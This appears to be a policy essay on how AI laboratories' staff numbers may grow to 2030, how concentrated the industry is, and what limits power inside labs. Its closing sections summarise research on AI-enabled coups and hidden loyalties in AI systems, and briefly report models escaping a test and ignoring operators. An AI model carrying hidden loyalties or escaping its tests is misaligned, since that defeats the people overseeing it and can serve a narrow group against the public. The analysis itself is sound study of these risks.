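Computing power may limit revenue before demand does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. At that ratio, annual revenue of $1.09 trillion would require about $630 billion of compute a year. All the commitments Anthropic had signed by November total about $900 billion and run to 2045. To reach $1.09 trillion, Anthropic would need cheaper computing, higher prices or far larger contracts, and suppliers would have to find the chips and electricity.

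The low elasticity is also unlikely to last. With 10,000 to 17,000 employees at those revenues, Anthropic would have $33 million to $66 million in revenue per employee, compared with about $7 million at Nvidia now. The next table shows how much its staff would grow if it hired as Microsoft or Google did while their revenue grew from $30 billion to $100 billion.

| Elasticity | Anthropic's staff if revenue grows 1.5-fold a year | If revenue doubles every year |
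|---|---|---|
| 0.41, Anthropic so far | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.70, as at Microsoft | 16,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.89, as at Google | 22,000 | 62,000 |

These results suggest that a leading laboratory could more plausibly have tens of thousands of employees in 2030 than hundreds of thousands. Google's and Facebook's early hiring also supports the lower part of this range. Laboratories could find that many general staff without much trouble, but they would still compete for the same few leading researchers.

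A safety pause would matter less here than in the first scenario. If a pause kept Anthropic's revenue flat for one of the four years and revenue doubled in each of the other three, the company would have about 12,000 employees at its present elasticity instead of 17,000. Anthropic is unlikely to pause alone. Mowshowitz took its filing to mean that it would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not automate AI research.

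Governments could impose a slowdown on all the leading laboratories. According to Grace, Bostrom expected that large powers might monitor or take control of AI projects if they foresaw very rapid progress, and that large projects would be easier to watch than small secret ones. A laboratory with tens of thousands of people would be hard to hide. Regulation could slow revenue growth but add jobs, because laboratories would need staff to run the required tests and answer the regulator's questions.

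#### Agents halt hiring

In this scenario, when hiring stops matters more than the fact that it stops. If it stopped in September 2027, Anthropic would have about 14,000 employees in 2030 if it replaced those who left, or about 10,000 if it didn't and one in ten left each year. If hiring had stopped in September 2026 instead, with the same departure rate and no replacements, it would have about 3,500.

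A laboratory would stop hiring only if agents could do most of what new employees would have done, including choosing research problems, which agents have not yet shown they can do well. Customers and regulators would also have to accept fewer employees. For example, a law requiring human approval of certain decisions would keep some jobs open however capable the agents became.

Agents would ease the shortage of specialists but increase the need for chips. At list prices, each of OpenAI's heaviest users already runs agents that cost more than an average Anthropic employee. A laboratory whose revenue stopped growing might find it cheaper to keep some employees than to run more agents, unless the price of computing fell.

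A laboratory that relied on agents would also be more exposed to a safety pause. When OpenAI restricted work with its Astra models in August 2026, its staff could continue with other models and products. A company that had stopped hiring years earlier would have fewer people to take over from its agents if it had to switch them off, and it could not recruit and train thousands of replacements in a few weeks. For this reason, some laboratories may keep more staff than they need from day to day.

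The number of employees in 2030 may not be enough to tell which scenario came true. Anthropic could reach 14,000 because agents had replaced hiring or because its revenue had grown more slowly than it hoped.

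## Whether large laboratories concentrate AI development

A laboratory with 14,000 employees in 2030 might have one serious rival or ten, so its size alone does not show how concentrated the industry is. Concentration can mean that a few firms have the leading models, that a few firms have most of the sales or computing power, or that a few people control what a firm does. One kind can rise while another falls. DeepSeek's R1 increased the number of firms with strong models but took very little business from the leaders. A laboratory that replaced most of its staff with agents would give its leaders more power even if it gained no customers.

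### Firms with leading models

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, according to the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They used a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. The gap between two models' scores, d, gives the chance that people will prefer the higher-ranked model's answer:

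P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 16 points in September 2024, so people would have preferred it only 52% of the time. It led Meta's fifth-place model by 50 points, enough that people would have preferred it 57% of the time.

The order has kept changing since. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google's best models were often outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax. By the end of the year Google was back among the top three. About ten companies, half of them Chinese, were within months of the best models. This part of the industry is therefore less concentrated than it was in 2023, at least among released models, since outsiders cannot rank the models that laboratories keep for their own use.

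### Shares of compute and sales

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms more weight than small ones. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

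#### Compute

The table applies the index to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five laboratories were using in December 2025. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
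| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The index is close to 2,000, the value for five equal firms, so none of the five dominates the others. If Google DeepMind's use were at the top of its range, about 2.5 million chips, the index would be roughly 2,450.

These shares leave out every other developer, including all Chinese ones, so the true index is lower. If the five used three-quarters of all AI developers' compute, they would contribute only about 1,250 points to it, and the many smaller developers would add little.

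#### Sales to businesses

Market shares are harder to find. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates how much businesses use each company's models through an API, the connection that lets a customer's software call a model. For late 2025 it gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Aigazine. Meta had 8%, and the last 4% was spread across companies such as Cohere, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to The Pulse by 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*. The index is then:

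40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

The remaining 4% could add at most 16 points.

Menlo's earlier figures show that the index is a poor guide to which company is winning. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had half the market, which alone adds 2,500 points to the index. By mid-2025 Anthropic led with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%, according to the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). That puts the index between 2,100 and 2,300 points. The market was highly concentrated on all three dates, even though OpenAI lost half its share and Anthropic, once a fraction of its size, overtook it.

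A survey by another investor, a16z, found a different leader. OpenAI still took about 56% of large companies' spending on models, which would by itself add more than 3,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that the survey covered 100 technology chiefs at very large companies, who expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. The two surveys differ partly because Menlo measured usage through APIs, while a16z measured spending. The forecast for 2026 has turned out badly, since Anthropic earned far more than OpenAI in the third quarter.

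More recent data come from Ramp, a company that handles expenses for American businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of its customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid xAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). These percentages are not market shares, because a business can pay several suppliers, so squaring them would not measure concentration. Only 56.8% of customers paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is at least half of those that paid for AI. Ramp acknowledges in *Business AI adoption flatlines* that it also undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini free with Google's office software.

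Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examined revenue, the volume of text processed, downloads and web traffic as possible measures of market share, and found it difficult to get comparable data for the whole market. Thomas concluded that competition authorities will often have to study directly whether a firm faces effective competition, rather than start from its market share. The conflict between Menlo's and a16z's figures supports this, but the available figures consistently show that two or three companies receive most of what businesses spend on models.

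### How size could lead to concentration

Research and training cost a laboratory the same whether a thousand customers use the model or a million. Suppose a laboratory must spend $10 billion a year on research and training to keep up with the best models. A laboratory with $40 billion in yearly sales spends a quarter of its revenue this way, while one with $10 billion in sales spends all of it. The larger laboratory can charge less, keep more profit or pay for a bigger training run next. If that run produces a better model, the laboratory wins more customers and its lead in sales grows.

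#### Korinek and Vipra's argument

Korinek and Vipra built their analysis on this cost structure. They added that one model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread its costs over law, medicine and programming. An earlier version of the paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), concluded that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than several could. In the later version, after a year in which many rivals had caught up with GPT-4, they described the market as fiercely competitive and treated monopoly as a risk for the future.

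Their reasoning about the number of firms fits in a simple formula:

n = m × R ÷ F

A market can support at most n = mR/F equal-sized firms, where R is the market's yearly revenue, m is the share left after paying to serve customers, and F is what each firm must spend on research and training to keep up. With invented figures of R = $100 billion, m = 45% and F = $15 billion, the market supports three firms. If F then triples, the market supports two firms if R doubles and four if R quadruples. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

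Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than its compute costs. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A laboratory whose sales grew more slowly than Anthropic's would find it much harder to keep up with such spending.

Strong competition can reduce the number of firms. Korinek and Vipra noted that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. If that continued, no firm could recover the cost of training, and firms would leave the market until the rest could raise their prices. Search engines and social networks went through a similar period of losses before a few firms dominated.

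AI lacks the network effects that helped those companies. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, but a ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT. Users' conversations can help improve a model, though they are not the main source of progress. Korinek and Vipra thought a different feedback loop could matter more. A laboratory with a better model can use it, even before releasing it, to develop the next one faster. METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, though by less than twofold, which suggests that this loop has begun. Rivals have similar models, so the loop has not yet let any laboratory get far ahead.

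The theory also fits AI less well than it did in 2024, because serving customers has turned out to be expensive. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, a cost that rises with sales. Larger firms have no great advantage in serving users, apart from discounts on chips and better engineering.

#### Klepper's shake-outs

The economist Steven Klepper explained why many industries begin with a large number of firms and end with a few. The United States had more than 200 car makers around 1909, and by the 1930s three companies made most of its cars. In Klepper's 1996 model, an industry can concentrate in this way without a decisive invention or unfair conduct.

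In the model, firms do research to lower the cost of each unit they make. A saving of $10 per car is worth $10,000 to a firm that makes 1,000 cars and $1 million to one that makes 100,000. The larger firm therefore does more research, lowers its costs further and keeps growing. Expanding quickly is expensive, so early entrants benefit from having had longer to grow. As prices fall, newcomers, which must start small, can no longer make a profit. Entry stops, and the smaller and less able firms leave.

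A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose research spending of r lowers the cost of each unit by k√r, where k is the firm's skill at research. A firm that makes q units gains:

q × k√r − r

The gain is largest when r = (kq ÷ 2)², so a firm twice as large spends four times as much on research and saves twice as much per unit.

Leading laboratories fit some of Klepper's theory. They spend more on research as they grow, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run is worth most to the firm with the most users. But a laboratory can expand faster than a car maker could, because it can rent chips instead of building factories. Korinek and Vipra noted that xAI's model was in the top three within 17 months of the company's founding. Published methods and distillation also let small firms benefit from research that larger ones paid for, whereas firms in Klepper's theory keep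 most of the savings from their research. The early leader has also already lost its place, which should be rare in an industry that fits Klepper's theory.

Some industries avoid a shake-out for a long time. Klepper and Peter Thompson later studied lasers, where firms made different products for surgery, manufacturing and research, and the number of producers grew for decades. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) considers a similar future in which a different firm makes the best model for each specialist use. It also describes a market in which models are interchangeable, like crude oil, but cost so much to train that only very large companies can take part. Interchangeable models would keep prices low but would not necessarily let small firms in.

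Investors, rather than research, may cause the first shake-out. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warned that an AI collapse like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Google and Meta would probably survive because they have profits from other businesses.

#### What depends on compute and what on staff

This mechanism depends mainly on compute. Larger sales pay for more chips, which allow more experiments and larger training runs, and serving the customers this attracts also takes chips. Staff matter most in selling to businesses, and a small laboratory can leave part of that work to cloud companies and consultants.

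Researchers matter at every stage, but how many a laboratory has depends partly on its compute. Korinek and Vipra observed that researchers prefer employers that have enough chips for advanced work and other strong researchers. A new firm therefore has to pay extra to attract them. A large headcount is mostly a result of these preferences. A law that capped laboratories' staff but not their compute would probably do little to reduce concentration.

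### What keeps the field open

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, because a customer can run one on any cloud for little more than the cost of the chips. Grogan argues that such models have ended the large developers' advantage, and points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and got better results by doing more work on the model afterwards. But that later work is also expensive and serves every customer at once, so it favours large firms just as pre-training does.

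Sales data give the argument limited support. Chinese open-weight models made up only about 1% of business API use in Menlo's late-2025 figures. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported that demand for them had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Both sources miss companies that run the models on their own computers, so they understate use. Even so, many customers pay for the best model when a cheaper one is available. The most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models accounted for 69.5% of businesses' spending in October 2026, slightly more than a month earlier, according to Kharazian.

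Open-weight models may have a larger effect on prices. The average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in one month that autumn. These models were probably one cause, along with better chips and competition between the leading laboratories.

#### Customers who switch

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. Between 20% and 45% of an AI company's paying customers were still paying a year later, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions. Customers switched more often when a company released a major new model. Consumers cared much more about having an AI service than about which company supplied it, and they were very sensitive to price.

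These results are strong evidence that habit alone would not preserve ChatGPT's early lead. The paper predicts that competition will hold prices down unless one company's models become much better than the others'. The cost mechanism above could produce such a gap, so easy switching protects competition only while several laboratories have models of similar quality. If one pulled ahead, easy switching would let customers move to it faster.

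Only about 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and businesses may behave differently. A bank that has connected a model to its records has more work to redo if it switches, but businesses have still changed providers. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers that same month, with 34.4% paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI. Many businesses already pay both, which makes it easier to shift work from one to the other.

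Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies in Ramp's data. Most of these top customers are start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Large, expert buyers like these can test several models and bargain over price. They could also switch labs at the same time, which would quickly change which lab leads.

#### Founders and their funding

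Anthropic is the best evidence that staff can leave a leading laboratory and build a serious rival. Its founders came from OpenAI, and within six years it was earning more revenue than OpenAI. Klepper found something similar in the car industry, where former employees of leading firms started many of the most successful later ones. The newer examples are less convincing, since neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines has yet trained a leading model.

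Newcomers can raise plenty of money, but the leading laboratories probably received most of the funding in the first half of 2026. Generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in that period, about twice as much as in all of 2025, and smaller model developers also closed rounds worth billions, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI's $122 billion round and the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February would make up 70% of the total if S&P counted both in full. A start-up with $2 billion could pay for about two weeks of OpenAI's planned computing for 2026.

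A November 2026 study by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, found that the market was dynamic and competitive (CCIA, 2026). It cited falling prices, frequent changes of leader and start-ups' success with new applications. The first two points match independent evidence. The start-ups' success is weaker evidence about concentration among laboratories, because many application companies build on a few laboratories' models and pay them for each use.

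### Deals that bring rivals closer

#### Hiring a start-up's leaders and licensing its technology

A large company can absorb a start-up without buying it. It hires the founders and most of the researchers, and pays the start-up to license its technology. The start-up uses the payment to compensate its investors and carries on with a smaller staff and a more modest plan. Because the large company doesn't acquire a controlling stake, the deal may escape the usual merger review.

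In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had trained its own large models, and agreed a licence worth $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suggested that the founders had realised that the market could support only a few developers as training costs rose. If so, these deals were partly a result of concentration as well as a cause, because the start-ups might have stopped developing leading models anyway.

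Google used the same method in July 2025, when it reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and hire its leaders. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, it also hired Scale's chief executive. These deals make it harder to keep the field open, because founders who might have competed with a large company work for it instead. But they may also encourage people to start laboratories, since a founder who fails to catch up can still expect a large payment.

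#### Stakes held by cloud companies

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI over several years. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by late 2024, and by February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion. According to Grogan, much of the invested money returned to the investors as payment for cloud computing. An investor that sells computing to a company earns more when the company spends more, whereas an ordinary investor wants the company to keep its costs down.

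These stakes probably reduced concentration among the leading laboratories by increasing their number. Without Amazon's and Google's money and chips, Anthropic might never have become large enough to compete with OpenAI. But the stakes also increased another kind of concentration, by making the laboratories more dependent on companies that compete with them. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft could use its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier to hold OpenAI back. OpenAI has since spread its work across several suppliers, which reduces that risk.

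#### Rules that cost the same for everyone

Safety rules that cost every developer a similar amount can favour large firms. If testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $68 billion a year, as Anthropic does, and 10% for a start-up that earns $200 million. Vipra and Korinek also warned that established firms could lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

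Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small firms. California's law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Compliance is also a minor obstacle for anyone trying to train a leading model, because the compute costs billions of dollars. It probably matters more to small companies that adapt existing models.

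An agreement to slow development could matter much more. Depending on its terms, it could protect the current leaders from newcomers or give those behind time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown might be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Acting together is also difficult because competition law normally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit output, and The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. Sam Altman said that any slowdown should avoid looking like collusion or like companies writing their own rules, according to 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026).

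### What competition authorities have done

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had gained rights including shares of the laboratories' revenue, some control or consultation rights, and commitments from the laboratories to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a laboratory to change supplier, and could give the investor sensitive information or leave other developers short of computing and engineers. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

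Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 about firms that control essential inputs, about established companies that could steer customers to their own models, and about partnerships between the largest players. It later decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, which made it possible to review similar deals in future, but cleared the deal because it expected little harm to competition. In 2024 it ended its reviews of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, and in March 2025 it ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, after finding that none met the legal tests for a merger investigation.

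The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. That September it stopped pursuing the Inflection deal, after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to examine mergers that member states could not review themselves. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Meta was unfairly shutting rival AI companies out of WhatsApp. That investigation concerns access to users, which is where a parent company's existing business helps its laboratory most.

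Korinek and Vipra note that the American, British and European authorities also issued a joint statement in July 2024 on market power, partnerships and the control of inputs. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) gives a reason for their interest, which is that forecasts of large economic gains from AI assume wide access to good, affordable tools. That access depends on markets staying open to new firms and on users being able to switch providers at low cost.

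None of the partnership reviews described here blocked a deal. Merger law is designed for cases in which one company buys or gains control of another, and a laboratory that grows by winning customers does neither. If concentration comes mainly from the cost of research and training, authorities can stop a leading laboratory from taking over its rivals, but they cannot easily enable a small firm to afford a comparable training run.

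### Control inside a laboratory

Even if many laboratories compete, very few people could hold power over AI if each laboratory has only a handful of leaders who answer to nobody. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case, how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country.

The paper starts from the fact that people seeking to take power have always needed many others to help them. Soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order, leak a plan or resign. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. The paper identifies three conditions that would make this more dangerous. Institutions might build AI systems that are loyal to their leaders personally, someone might give a system a loyalty that others cannot detect, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful systems.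 The paper recommends independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules on what AI systems may help with, and access to advanced models for several separate groups.

The same reasoning applies to a company. A laboratory's leaders need their researchers, so researchers can restrain them by threatening to leave. The question is how much this has restrained leaders in practice.

#### OpenAI in November 2023

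On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The letter shows that staff could overturn a decision by the people formally in charge. Nearly everyone signed, another employer was ready to hire them all, and OpenAI could not have continued without them. A laboratory whose AI agents could do most of the research would have found it much easier to let them go.

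But the employees used their power to restore a chief executive, against a board whose job was to supervise him. Many were also waiting to sell shares at a price that the crisis put at risk. The episode is good evidence that staff had power, but it does little to show that they use it to restrain management.

#### The letters of 2026

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse military uses of AI that Anthropic had already refused, including autonomous weapons. More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI signed within the first days, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They made up about 1% of OpenAI's staff and less than 0.1% of Alphabet's, few enough that neither company would have had trouble operating without them.

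A larger petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The latest headcounts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory total about 18,400, so roughly 7% of the staff at such companies may have signed.

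This petition provides little evidence about whether staff can overrule their managers, because many managers agreed with it. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported its aims. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also noted that the signatories asked the government for help. They did not threaten to strike or resign.

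Staff concerns may still have had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to them, although OpenAI attributed its own pause to the hacking ability of its models. According to 新浪网's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026), a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a post that received more than 150 million views. Altman told employees the same week that OpenAI might slow its development. One informed person can evidently put pressure on a company alone by speaking publicly. Replacing staff with agents would weaken this check too, since fewer people would know what the laboratory was doing.

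#### Objections

Leaders do not yet have the obedient workforce that the argument depends on. OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 without being told to, so a leader who relied on agents for something illegal would be taking a serious risk. Agents also still need human direction. This objection weakens as agents improve, and models that ignore their operators are a poor safeguard against such a leader.

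A company's leaders also depend on people outside it. Anthropic's leaders need cloud companies to supply chips, customers to pay for them, and governments to let the company operate. They would still need all three if they replaced every employee, and controlling a laboratory gives them far less power than controlling a state would. But outsiders can only object to what they know about, and much of what they learn about laboratories comes from employees.

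The most important objection depends on how many laboratories there are. If several have models of similar strength, no leader has sole access to the most powerful systems, and rivals and governments can use their own models to detect or resist an attempt to seize power. Competition would do more to limit the leaders of a laboratory whose staff had lost their influence than to stop a leader who secretly uses a much stronger unreleased model, because outsiders may not find out that one laboratory has pulled ahead until it has used the advantage.
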